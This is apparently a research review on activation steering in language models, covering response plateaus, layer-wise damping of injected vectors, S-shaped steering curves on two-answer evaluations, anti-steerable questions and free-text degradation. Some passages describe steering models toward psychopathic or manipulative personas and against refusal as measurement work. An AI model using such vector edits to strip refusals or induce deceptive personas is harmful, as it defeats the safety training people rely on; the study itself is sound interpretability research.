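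Finlayson and colleagues found a related difference in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. Two real activations usually had a barrier between them, a zone where a small turn changes the later activations unusually fast. Pairs of artificial activations with matching statistics generally had none. Barrier height alone separated real pairs from artificial ones with a score of 0.94 to 0.996, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Artificial activations also behaved more like real ones as they passed through more layers, which fits the idea of gradual correction.

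### A test with mixtures of directions

*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) tests the more specific prediction about concept directions in a way that avoids the earlier flaw. It compares concept directions with mixtures of them. If a model corrects errors concept by concept, a mixture should need a larger push than either direction alone, because a push of the same size moves each concept less.

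The plateau-breaking angle is how far the last token's activation at layer 2 must turn, with its length fixed, before the activation at the second-to-last layer moves past a threshold. Each curve of movement against angle is the median over 30 five-token prompts. For each pair of directions, the threshold is half of the largest movement that the less responsive direction can produce. Any rising curve reaches such a threshold, even a straight line, so the angle is useful for comparing directions but doesn't prove that a plateau exists.

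Suppose that one direction alone breaks the plateau at an amount X and the other at Y, where the amount is the sine of the angle. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then mixed the two in varying proportions and fitted the amounts x and y at which each mixture broke the plateau to

(x/X)^p + (y/Y)^p = 1

This curve is a superellipse. At p = 2 it is an ordinary ellipse, and mixtures break the plateau at the same rescaled size as the pure directions. As p grows, the curve approaches a rectangle, where each direction has an independent threshold. If X and Y are equal, an even mixture must be longer than a pure direction by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p) to break the plateau, which is 4.6% longer at p = 2.3, 12% at p = 3 and 41% as p goes to infinity.

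They fitted p for six kinds of direction. The contrastive directions are differences of means, built like ordinary steering vectors, and cover 14 concepts (such as gender and wealth), 10 natural languages and 9 programming languages. The most demanding control was built the same way but from randomly paired prompts, so the difference had no consistent meaning.

| Direction | Mean p | 95% interval | Median p |
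|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 |
| Found by searching for large downstream effects | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 |
| Differences of randomly paired prompts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 |
| Directions of greatest variation in activations | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 |

The contrastive result held in all six models tested: Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. It also held for edits at layers 5, 10 and 20, for edits that added a vector instead of turning the activation, and with KL divergence as the measure. Gradually rotating the contrastive directions toward random ones lowered p steadily from about 2.4 to 2.

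With an exponent p above 2, a model can be more sensitive to each concept direction than to the directions around it, because mixing concepts weakens the response. At p = 2, a model with 4,096 dimensions has at most 4,096 independent sensitivities, too few to favour a larger number of concepts. If the model is highly sensitive to two concepts, it is also highly sensitive to mixtures of them, often more so than to a third, weaker concept. It therefore can't respond more to every concept than to every meaningless mixture.

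The measured penalty is small, about 5% extra length for an even mixture. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true penalty is higher because contrastive directions only approximate the model's own. In a small artificial network with known concepts, p was 3 to 3.4 along the exact directions and 2.3 to 2.6 along directions whose cosine similarity to them was about 0.8. That network had two layers and an unusual activation function, so the result shows that approximate directions can lower p but gives little evidence of how large the effect is in a language model.

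The exponent p can't identify concepts by itself either. In preliminary work, a search for directions with the highest p found some that did not behave like concepts. The results are good evidence that models treat steering-type directions differently from random ones, but they don't establish whether error correction is the reason.

### Later layers damp an injected vector

Another way to study small edits is to follow the added vector through the model. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) added concept vectors to Llama 3.1 8B and compared the residual stream at each later layer with that of an unedited run. Over these layers, the cosine similarity between the two streams returned toward 1, and the component of their difference along the added vector decayed exponentially.

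The cosine could be rising simply because the stream grows and a fixed vector makes up a smaller part of it. That growth can't explain the decay along the vector. Each layer adds to the stream, so the component along the vector shrinks only if later layers add something that points the other way.

A vector can fade in its original direction and still affect the output, because later layers may have passed on its influence in another form. In the same study, Hahami and colleagues added a vector to one of ten sentences and asked the model which one they had altered. The model chose correctly up to 88% of the time when the edit was at layer 2, compared with 10% by chance. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), which trained steering vectors to improve reasoning, also reports only partial loss. The shifts a vector produced had cosines of at least 0.8 at the next layer. These declined with depth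 but stayed above 0.3, then rose again in later layers.

Damping also occurs in unedited models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that, in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer has just added, with an average cosine of about −0.2 between their contributions. When they scaled one layer's contribution from zero to twice its normal size, the next layer's opposition grew almost linearly, but beyond that range the opposition began to weaken. The next layer cancelled some directions almost completely and reinforced others.

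Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this correction is why steering often needs large strengths, but they did not test that explanation. The correction is also unlikely to be the main cause of plateaus, because GPT-2 has clear plateaus and is one of the two model families in which they found no such correction. Proportional correction wouldn't create a flat start either. If later layers remove 40% of every added vector, the remaining 60% still grows linearly with the edit's strength, but with a lower slope.

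The model's response can start out flat only if its layers remove a larger share of small edits than of large ones. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) describes something similar in diffusion language models, which write by refining a whole passage over many steps. Later layers corrected most of an early edit to the model's internal estimate of its progress, but edits toward extreme values persisted.

### How plateaus can coexist with smooth steering curves

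Steering studies often find that log-odds change smoothly and nearly linearly, starting from the smallest steering strengths. These studies differ from the typical plateau experiment in four ways.

| | Plateau experiment | Steering experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Usually the first or second | Usually in the middle |
| Direction | Often random, or toward an unrelated prompt | Difference of means for one trait |
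| Positions | Usually the last token of a short prompt | Often the whole prompt or every generated token |
| Measure | Total movement of the output | Log-odds or probability of the target answer |

The model's response depends on which layer is edited. Janiak and colleagues got smoother curves when they edited Qwen2-1.5B after layer 7 than after layer 1, though a clear jump remained. Braun steers at layer 13 by default, which leaves fewer later layers to sharpen such a jump.

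The model's response also depends on the edit's direction. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that 86% to 94% of a random edit, measured by squared length, falls in directions that don't affect the output. A random edit would then act like one only 24% to 37% as long, and its remaining effects would be scattered across the vocabulary, whereas a steering vector moves many tokens consistently toward the trait. In Gemma-2-9B, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that at every angle, the wealth and gender directions moved later activations more than random directions did for at least 63% of prompts. The concept directions still had plateaus.

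Token positions are a less certain explanation. Taimeskhanov and colleagues edited every position, so attention could have combined many small changes into a larger one at the last token. This is plausible, but Lee and Heimersheim also edited every position and still found a plateau.

The choice of measure can't be the whole explanation either. Total movement includes changes unrelated to the target answer, and KL divergence flattens the start of any curve. But Janiak and colleagues also plotted the difference in logits between the two prompts' top predictions, which is the log-odds between those tokens, and it jumped in much the same way.

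Averaging may hide some of the jumps. If the border between regions lies at a different edit strength for each prompt, the average response over hundreds of prompts rises gradually even though the response to any single prompt does not. An edit may also be small enough to stay within one region, where the response is weak but steady. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

Finlayson and colleagues came closest to a direct test by looking for borders along actual steering directions. At layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, they turned activations from English text toward the average for Chinese text. They found two basins, regions in which later activations change slowly, with a barrier between them. The model's most likely next token was English in the first basin and Chinese in the second. They also found basins for refusing and complying in Llama 3 8B Instruct. Moving only the first token of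 a reply into the refusal basin made the model refuse a harmless request.

If steering works by crossing such borders, the best strength should be the one that lands each activation inside the target basin. Finlayson and colleagues chose each token's strength this way and compared the results with those from the best fixed strength. On Wikipedia text similar to the tuning text, the share of next tokens that were Chinese rose only from 68.1% to 69.1%. On other web text, it rose from 74.8% to 77.9%. Choosing the ideal strength for every token after the fact would have given 79.1% and 82.4%, so the basins account for some, but far from all, of the variation between tokens.

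Plateaus do not seem to be confined to early layers or random directions. Experiments have shown that plateaus soften when the edit is made at a later layer, that concept directions have more effect than random ones, and that steering can carry an activation across a border. Together these facts may produce the smooth curves, but that is still a conjecture. Testing it would mean increasing one steering vector in fine steps from zero on individual prompts, recording both the log-odds and the total movement, and changing the layer and the edited positions one at a time.

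## Tests with fixed answers: the shape of the response curve

Several groups have run part of that experiment. They asked models questions with two possible answers, increased the strength of a steering vector in steps, and recorded the log-odds at each step.

### Reading the answer from the logits

Most of the questions come from the Model-Written Evaluations. Ethan Perez and colleagues created this collection by having a language model write about 1,000 questions on each of more than 100 traits. A typical question quotes a statement and asks whether the model being tested would say it, with "Yes" and "No" as the options. Which answer matches the trait depends on the statement.

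The experimenter calculates the log-odds of the trait's answer from the two options' logits at the answer position, without sampling or judging any text. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that the two option letters consistently had the highest logits, so ignoring the rest of the vocabulary loses little. They also preferred the logit difference to the probability because softmax would bend the response curve.

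### Five personas and an S-curve

Bigelow and colleagues measured the most detailed curves. They chose five personas that models rarely adopt unprompted: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. They added each persona's difference-of-means vector at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where a preliminary search had found the largest effect. They used 33 strengths from −10 to 10, 21 of them between −1 and 1.

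They also varied the number of examples placed before the question, up to 128. In each example, the assistant gave the persona's answer. For each of 25 prompt lengths, they averaged the probability of the persona's answer over 100 random sequences of examples.

This average changed roughly linearly between strengths of −1 and 1. At larger strengths it followed the S-curve that their derivation predicts. The S-curve held from −3 to 3 for psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, but only from −1.5 to 1.5 for the two nihilistic personas.

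The straight part is the section of the S-curve around 50%, where the curve is nearly a straight line. At log-odds of 1, the probability is 73% and the line gives 75%, but at log-odds of 2, the probability is 88% and the line gives 100%. Probability therefore looks linear only while the log-odds stay within about 1 of zero, and examples in the prompt can move the starting point outside that range.

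To describe steering and examples together, Bigelow and colleagues fitted

log-odds = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

where m is the steering strength and N the number of examples. The constant b is the log-odds with no steering and no examples, and a is the amount that each unit of strength adds. The other two constants describe the examples. Because the power 1−α is below 1, each further example adds less than the one before.

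Each combination of model and persona got its own four constants, which had to account for 725 averages. The test was to leave out a few neighbouring strengths, fit the formula to the rest and predict the missing values. The predictions correlated closely with the measurements:

| Model and task | Correlation on held-out data |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, five personas | 0.98 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, five personas | 0.98 |
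| Gemma-2-9B, five personas | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sentiment labels with swapped meanings | 0.96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, traits it already tends to claim | 0.87 |

A formula with four constants has little room to overfit 725 values, but the test is easier than the correlations suggest. The fits used 29 strengths, the number left after dropping ±5 and ±10, so they apparently exclude the largest edits. Most held-out strengths also had measured neighbours on both sides. And a correlation can be high simply because the formula captures the large difference between prompts with no examples and prompts with a hundred.

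### Past the end of the S-curve

At larger strengths the formula failed, and the probability of the persona's answer converged on 0.5, even after many examples that would otherwise have made that answer nearly certain. The strength at which this began varied between personas. It was highest for narcissism, which also responded least to small edits and needed the most examples. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the model has a weaker signal for narcissism. A shorter steering vector would also explain the weak response to steering, but not why the persona needed more examples.

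An average of 0.5 doesn't have to mean that the model is undecided. The persona's answer is "Yes" for half of the statements and "No" for the other half. If the model answers "Yes" with the same probability q whatever the statement, the average probability of the persona's answer is

½·q + ½·(1 − q) = ½

A model that always answers "Yes" would therefore produce the same average as one that guesses. This fits the theoretical result that a large enough edit makes the output independent of the prompt. Plotting the two halves of the questions separately would show whether the model was giving the same answer every time.

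In phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect on behaviour. Bigelow and colleagues consider three explanations: the model may represent these personas non-linearly, their method may have built poor vectors, or the model may not represent the personas distinctly at all. Even in models that did respond, steering typically worked at only one or a few layers. The high correlations therefore describe how steering behaves where it works, and are little evidence of how often it works.

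### How steering and examples add up

In the fitted formula, steering and examples make separate contributions to the log-odds, so more of one can make up for less of the other. The persona's answer becomes the more likely one when the log-odds pass zero. Solving for the number of examples gives the crossover point:

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

For example, with the made-up values a = 1, b = −4, γ = 1 and 1−α = 0.5, the crossover point is (4 − m)².

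| Strength m | Examples needed to reach 50% | Probability after 9 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 27% |
| 1 | 9 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 73% |
| 3 | 1 | 88% |

The first unit of strength replaces seven examples, the second five and the third three. Each unit adds the same amount to the log-odds, but the earliest examples in a prompt add more than later ones, so it takes fewer of them to match one unit.

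Near the crossover, a small change in the number of examples or the strength can flip which answer is more likely. With nine examples, raising the strength from 0.9 to 1.1 is enough, though the probability only moves from 47.5% to 52.5%. Larger constants would make the change more abrupt. If a, b and γ were all five times larger, the formula for N* would give the same crossover points, but the same increase in strength would move the probability from 38% to 62%.

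Bigelow and colleagues predicted the crossover points for held-out strengths, and their predictions correlated with the measured points at 0.97 in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma and at 0.91 in Qwen. An edit that leaves the answer unchanged after a short prompt can therefore flip it after a longer one, which matters for safety testing. The number of examples needed also depends on the model, and Llama-3.1-70B began to match the personas after only a few.

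### Inputs that move the wrong way

The derivation behind the S-curve implies that steering shifts the log-odds of every prompt by the same amount. Averages over 100 prompts can't test this, and Bigelow and colleagues note that their formula fits averages better than it fits the raw data. Tan and colleagues had already found that the shifts varied widely between individual questions.

They used 40 datasets and two models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. They added the steering vector at one layer, to the last token of each question, using seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They fitted a straight line to the log-odds of the trait's answer and called its slope the steerability. A slope of 2 means each unit of strength adds about 2 to those log-odds. The slope measures the size and direction of the response but not how straight it is, because a line can be fitted to any curve.

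Within every dataset, slopes varied widely between questions, and some were negative. Questions with negative slopes are anti-steerable, and they made up almost half of several datasets. The slopes formed one cluster in the dataset on accepting a neutral change of goals and two in the dataset on preferring small immediate rewards. In some datasets with two clusters, one cluster was below zero.

The answer labels explain part of this. Tan and colleagues had balanced their training data so that the trait's answer was equally often "A" and "B" and, where it applied, equally often "Yes" and "No", but the slopes still depended on the label. One dataset responded more strongly when the trait's answer was "B", and another when it was "A". Correcting a model's general preference for one letter wouldn't remove this effect, because that would change where the answer starts, not how far steering moves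 it. In some datasets the labels accounted for much of the variation between questions, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

A label bias can produce an average curve that looks healthy. Suppose, as an illustration, that each unit of strength adds 0.5 to the log-odds of the trait's answer and also adds 1 to the log-odds of "B" over "A". The slope is then 1.5 for questions where the trait's answer is "B" and −0.5 where it is "A". If the two kinds of question are equally common and all start at 50%, the results are:

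| Strength | Average log-odds | Probability if the answer is "B" | Probability if the answer is "A" | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 82% | 38% | 60% |
| 2 | 1 | 95% | 27% | 61% |
| 4 | 2 | 99.8% | 12% | 56% |
| 6 | 3 | 99.99% | 5% | 52% |

The average log-odds rise in a straight line, even though half of the questions move the wrong way at every strength. The average probability rises, levels off near 61% and falls back toward 50%, although no individual question levels off there or reverses. A bend in an average curve is therefore weak evidence that individual responses bend. The same averaging effect might contribute to the collapse to 0.5 in the persona experiments, if those vectors also favoured "Yes" or "No".

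Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability depends mostly on the dataset, because the datasets' slopes had a rank correlation of 0.77 between the two models. They checked whether the worst datasets just needed a different layer, but the best layer was the same for almost all of them. They also added instructions for or against the trait to the test prompts. Datasets that had responded well generally still did, with rank correlations of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen, but the vectors worked less well on average.

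### What predicts a reliable vector

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for properties of the training data that would identify an unreliable vector before use. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 datasets, mostly at a strength of 1. About a third of all questions were anti-steerable, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

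In Braun's thesis, the average shift in the six most steerable datasets was 2.12 to 3.15 in log-odds, depending on the prompts used to build the vector. This multiplies the odds of the trait's answer by about 8 to 23. Even so, the odds moved the wrong way on 9.5% to 22.5% of the questions in these datasets, and on about half of those in the six least steerable datasets.

One useful predictor of a dataset's steerability is how closely the activation differences between its paired training texts agree in direction. The steering vector is the average of these differences, so it represents most of them well when they point in similar directions, but they partly cancel when they don't. In the most steerable datasets, the individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector, and in the least steerable ones more than four times as long. If all the differences in a dataset had the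 same length, these ratios would correspond to average cosines with the steering vector of about 0.5 and less than 0.25.

The other predictor is the separation between the two sets of activations. Braun and colleagues projected the activations onto the line through the two averages and calculated

d′ = (distance between the averages) / (typical spread within each set)

For two bell-shaped distributions with equal spread, a d′ of 1 leaves 31% of the activations on the wrong side of the midpoint, and a d′ of 4 leaves about 2%. Datasets with a higher d′ or greater directional agreement had larger average shifts and fewer anti-steerable questions.

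These correlations don't show that better agreement would make a vector more reliable, and one experiment suggests it might not. The researchers built vectors from seven types of prompt, some with instructions or worked examples that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Braun found that these additions made the individual differences agree much more closely. With some prompt types, ten training pairs were enough for a stable vector in most datasets. But no prompt type was clearly better at steering, and the share of anti-steerable questions stayed between 29% and 43%. The comparison may slightly understate how well the new prompts work, because the test questions matched the format of the original ones.

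The seven vectors for a dataset also pointed in different directions, with cosines from 0.07 to 0.86. They tended to succeed on the same datasets but not on the same questions, and for some pairs of prompt types the effects on individual questions were negatively correlated. Whether a question is anti-steerable therefore depends partly on the vector. Braun concludes that no single direction approximates the unreliable behaviours well. Alternatively, each vector may mix the trait with something specific to its prompt format, much as Tan and colleagues' vectors mixed traits with answer labels.

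The thesis also reports that trained linear classifiers could separate the two sets of activations almost completely, even for the less steerable datasets. This is weaker evidence than it may seem that the model represents those traits linearly, because there were only 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions. A linear boundary can nearly always separate so few points in so many dimensions, whatever their labels.

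### Newer predictors

In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) extended the search to six Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama models and 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two sets of activations. Across models, datasets and layers, its correlation with the slope of the response was 0.76, and directional agreement did nearly as well. The ratio's correlation was still 0.74 after they controlled for either the dataset or the layer.

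Some of this correlation may come from vector length alone. The slope is the change per multiple of the steering vector, so a longer vector makes a larger edit at the same strength, and it also has a higher signal-to-noise ratio. Vector length is less of a problem for the share of anti-steerable questions, because lengthening a vector makes a linear response larger without changing its sign. The link Braun and colleagues found between their predictors and that share is therefore stronger evidence about reliability.

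To find out why the ratio works, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations around a known concept direction. The ratio closely tracked how well the difference of means recovered that direction (rank correlation 0.91), but it was almost unrelated to how much the concept directions overlapped. Unreliable vectors may therefore be poor estimates of the right direction. But the artificial data can't rule out Braun's preferred explanation, because every concept in it was built with a true direction.

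Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, applied the model's final normalisation and vocabulary readout to activations from earlier layers and counted how often the top token was the correct answer. The highest accuracy at any layer predicted how far steering could raise the probability of a chosen answer. Across 24 sets of simple completions with two possible answers, the rank correlation was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. For continents, accuracy peaked at 0.70, and steering raised the chosen answer's probability by 77 percentage points in an 8-billion-parameter Llama. For odd and even numbers, accuracy stayed below 0.05, and steering typically added less than one point.

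This method needs no training, but it applies only to single-token answers, and its prediction depended on carefully matched tasks. Across five less similar tasks, the correlation was only 0.18 and not statistically significant. Edits worked at late layers, such as layer 22 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B, but had no effect on these factual completions at the usual middle layer.

### What two answers leave out

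A test that compares the probabilities of two answers can give a normal-looking result even when the model is very unlikely to produce either one. If a large edit reduces the probability of "Yes" to 0.03% and of "No" to 0.01%, the test still records 75% for "Yes", although the model would almost certainly write something else. Xu and colleagues guarded against this by tracking the combined probability of both answers.

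The damage can also appear only in the text the model generates. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that about a quarter of its prompts showed no meaningful shift in the logit difference at standard strengths. A strength of 8 almost always shifted it, but the completions were often incoherent or off-topic. The larger edit would have looked like a solution for the unresponsive prompts if only the fixed-answer measure had been used.

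An edit that leaves the first token intact can still damage a long answer, because small errors can accumulate. Many of the questions also ask what the model would say or do, so a higher probability of "Yes" to a manipulative statement shows a change in how the model describes itself. The model may or may not also behave more manipulatively.

Tan and colleagues acknowledge that free text is what ultimately matters and that they chose multiple choice because it is easier to measure objectively. They rely on earlier findings that results from the two formats generally agree and that, after a model has written "A" or "B", the rest of its answer usually fits that choice. These findings support using fixed answers to compare vectors at moderate strengths, but they don't establish that the same range of strengths is safe when the model writes free text. Bhattarai and Alhanai leave open the possibility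 that the vectors with the best separation, which shift the log-odds most, also damage fluency more.

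## Free text: when writing degrades and how

Free text is a harder test of a steering vector than a choice between two answers, because the model has to keep writing sensibly for hundreds of tokens while the edit stays in place. Researchers therefore have to check both how strongly the intended trait appears and whether the text is still coherent.

### The standard sweep

Most of these experiments use open-weight models. Researchers fix a vector and a layer, have the model answer the same prompts at a series of strengths, and score each answer separately for the intended trait and for coherence. The usable range is the set of strengths where both scores are acceptable.

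Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, varied the steering strength for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. The behaviours were personas (a pirate, a vegan advocate), personality traits, forms of misalignment such as deception, formatting habits, and imitations of public figures such as Marie Curie. For each vector, they paired 20 questions with five prompts that called for the behaviour and five that called for the opposite or for neutral behaviour. They added the vector at layer 15 with strengths from 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1 scored every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, coherence and relevance to the question.

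The trait score typically peaked at low to moderate strengths and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell from the start and approached zero at the largest strengths. A few behaviours, mostly formatting habits, kept improving with stronger edits. Across all trials, steered answers averaged 49 for coherence and 44 for relevance, compared with about 88 and 80 for answers from models that were only instructed to adopt the behaviour.

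The best strength differed between behaviours. It is less clear which behaviours are easiest to steer, because the paper's two sets of results are hard to reconcile. In the response curves, personas and formatting habits peaked highest, with personality traits lower. In the comparison with prompting, personality traits averaged 90.8 and personas only 67.1. Public figures did badly in both the curves and the comparison, where they averaged 51.4 with steering and 89.1 with a prompt. Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can change a model's manner but can't supply the facts needed to imitate a particular person.

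### More data allows larger coefficients

The best strength also depends on how many examples were used to build the vector. For the vegan persona, vectors built from few examples worked best at low strengths. Vectors built from many examples kept improving as the strength rose, and their text collapsed at a higher strength. Bas and Novak conclude that 10 examples are enough to find the direction, while 100 or more reduce the noise in it.

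Averaging can explain this. Each example contributes the trait's direction plus noise specific to that example, and averaging n examples shrinks the noise by a factor of √n. If the trait's part has length 1 and one example's noise has length 5, averaging 10 examples leaves noise of length 1.58, which makes up 71% of the vector's squared length. Averaging 100 examples leaves noise of length 0.5, which makes up 20%.

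Both vectors push equally far toward the trait at the same coefficient, but the noisier one makes an edit about 1.7 times as long. More data lets the coefficient go higher before the writing degrades, but some of that increase only reflects the coefficient's units, since the cleaner vector is shorter. The rest is a real gain, because less of the edit goes in irrelevant directions.

Across Bas and Novak's 50 behaviours, the distance between the two sets of activations did not predict the trait score (correlation −0.045). Bhattarai and Alhanai's signal-to-noise ratio did predict steerability well, but that ratio accounts for the spread within each set and predicts a change in log-odds. Bas and Novak instead compared the raw distance with the level of the trait score, which is also high for behaviours that the model shows without steering.

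### What a trait score misses

Summaries are a useful test because readers can check them for invented facts against the source text. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) had 13 Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, summarise chats, news articles and scientific papers. They steered the summaries' topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability at strengths from −5 to 5 times the difference vector, usually with 250 texts at each setting.

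In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the sentiment score kept rising up to a strength of 5, the largest tested. Similarity to human-written summaries was stable only between −1.5 and 1.5 and fell steadily outside that range. Choosing the strength by sentiment alone would therefore have produced the worst summaries.

Toxicity scores were misleading at both ends of the toxicity vector's sweep. Asked to summarise an article about household energy bills, a 1-billion-parameter Llama steered at 5 wrote one swear word over and over, which is very toxic but isn't a summary. Steered at −5, it mostly repeated "and", with an occasional "thoughtful" or "warm". That output contains nothing toxic, so an edit meant to prevent toxic language would look completely successful if judged only by a toxicity classifier.

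Whether the trait curve peaks or keeps rising depends partly on the judge. A classifier that responds to individual words can give nonsense a high score, as the lenient judge of Taimeskhanov and colleagues did. A judge that evaluates the whole answer is more likely to give nonsense a low score, which could explain part of the fall that Bas and Novak saw at high strengths.

Braun and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini rate 250 readability-steered summaries from 0 to 1:

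| Strength | Simplicity | Fluency | Faithfulness to the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| −2 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| −1.5 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| −1 | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| −0.5 | 0.41 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

Fluency and faithfulness stay close to their unsteered values at steering strengths between −1 and 1. Simplicity doesn't change linearly even within that range. A strength of −1 lowers it by 0.63, but a strength of 1 raises it by only 0.12, because the unsteered summaries were already fairly simple. Raising the strength from 0.5 to 1.5 lowers fluency by 0.30 without increasing simplicity.

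For some traits there may be no usable range of strengths. The 8-billion-parameter Llama produced toxic summaries only at strengths of about 2 or more, but the quality of its text dropped sharply above 1. Braun and colleagues attribute the high threshold for toxicity to safety training, which had taught the model to avoid toxic language.

When the prompt also asked for toxic language, moderate steering strengths produced it without the text breaking down completely. In Gemma 3 12B, a strength of 0.5 combined with a matching prompt moved sentiment about as far as a strength of 1.5 alone. This fits Bigelow and colleagues' finding that the effects of steering and evidence in the prompt are additive.

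### Invented facts, loops and endings

Braun and colleagues describe two stages of degradation. At large steering strengths, the model invents facts that suit the steered trait, and at still larger strengths it repeats words associated with that trait. One of their examples uses a news article about Finnair, which had admitted flying over Ukraine after denying it. The unsteered 1-billion-parameter Llama reported the criticism and the apology. At a sentiment strength of 1.5, it wrote that people had praised the airline for reassuring passengers. At −1.5, it wrote of widespread outrage and suggested that pilots might have contributed to the crash of another airline's plane.

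These summaries are readable, so a coherence score that measures only fluency would miss the errors. Sentiment steering led to more invented details than readability steering, plausibly because changing the tone, unlike changing the vocabulary, often requires different events. In the readability table, fluency is already lower than faithfulness at 1.5, so the order of the two stages probably depends on the trait.

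*Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering* distinguishes repetition from truncation, in which the answer ends too early, and sets numerical criteria for each. It steers Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on seven behaviours relevant to alignment. Collapse began abruptly under some conditions, and how likely it was depended on the combination of behaviour and direction as well as on steering strength.

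Steering can also keep a model from finishing its answer. Raj tested sycophancy, refusal and hallucination in free text on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using steering strengths that had already kept capability losses within his limit of 3 percentage points. He allowed up to 4,096 tokens for answers that ran long. Llama 3.1 8B still failed to finish 7 of 24 answers when steered against refusal and 5 of 24 when steered toward hallucination. The other three models always finished.

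Steering could plausibly cause both truncated and endless answers by changing the probability of the special token that ends an answer. A steering vector changes this token's logit along with all the others. If the chance of ending is 1% at each token, answers average 100 tokens. Adding 2 to the log-odds of ending cuts the average to about 14, and subtracting 2 raises it to about 730. The same vector could therefore truncate answers when applied in one direction and make them endless when applied in the other. No one appears to have tested this.

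Failed answers can also be left out of the results. Raj removed the 12 unfinished answers, together with their matched comparisons, before judging the rest. Bas and Novak treated an answer as missing when the judge refused to score it or gave too little probability to any numerical score. Both choices are reasonable for comparing readable answers, but they can make an edit look safer than it is unless the paper also reports how many answers failed.

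### Asymmetry between directions

Reversing a vector doesn't always produce an equal and opposite effect. On news summaries by the smallest Llama, a sentiment strength of 2 raised the score from −0.08 to 0.79, while −2 lowered it only to −0.55. In the positive direction, the first unit of strength added 0.28 and the second added 0.59. A straight line fitted to the first unit would have underestimated the effect of the second by about half.

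Raj found larger departures from symmetry. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 4 for the target behaviour:

| Behaviour | Negative steering | No steering | Positive steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Only sycophancy changed as intended when steered in both directions. Steering toward refusal did not increase it. Steering in either direction seemed to increase hallucination, which suggests that the edit itself may have disrupted the model's recall of facts. Raj used 24 prompts per behaviour and a single judge without checking it against human ratings, so the small differences are uncertain.

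All of these vectors had worked on multiple-choice questions. On questions held back for the final test, the chosen edits raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12 percentage points, while random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The edits were therefore specific to the behaviours, yet two of the three did not carry over cleanly to free text. This is evidence against Tan and colleagues' assumption that the two formats generally agree.

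Asymmetry can arise when a model is already near the top of the scale in one direction, as with the simple summaries. It can also arise because an activation that already points partly along the steering vector turns less when the vector is added than when it is subtracted. A coefficient of −1 can therefore disturb the next layer more than a coefficient of 1.

### The cost to general ability

Researchers often measure damage with perplexity, the exponential of cross-entropy. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so a lower value means more predictable text. Researchers either test how well the steered model predicts real text or use an evaluator to calculate how predictable the steered model's own output is. The second method can miss repetition because the next word of a loop is easy to predict, so researchers also count repeated phrases. Braun and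 colleagues found that the share of distinct word pairs was the most sensitive measure at moderate steering strengths.

*Right Token, Right Time* (2026) reports both fluency measures and judges' preferences for Llama 3.1 8B answering general instructions. Full steering raised perplexity from 23.0 to 48.6 and a measure of repeated three-word phrases from 0.01 to 0.12. Two judges preferred the steered answer to the unsteered one only 38% and 40% of the time. The mildest setting brought perplexity down to 27.2 and repetition to 0.03, but the judges still preferred the steered answer only 40% and 42% of the time. Restoring fluency recovered little of the lost quality. The judges may have disliked what the steering made the model say, even when the text was fluent.

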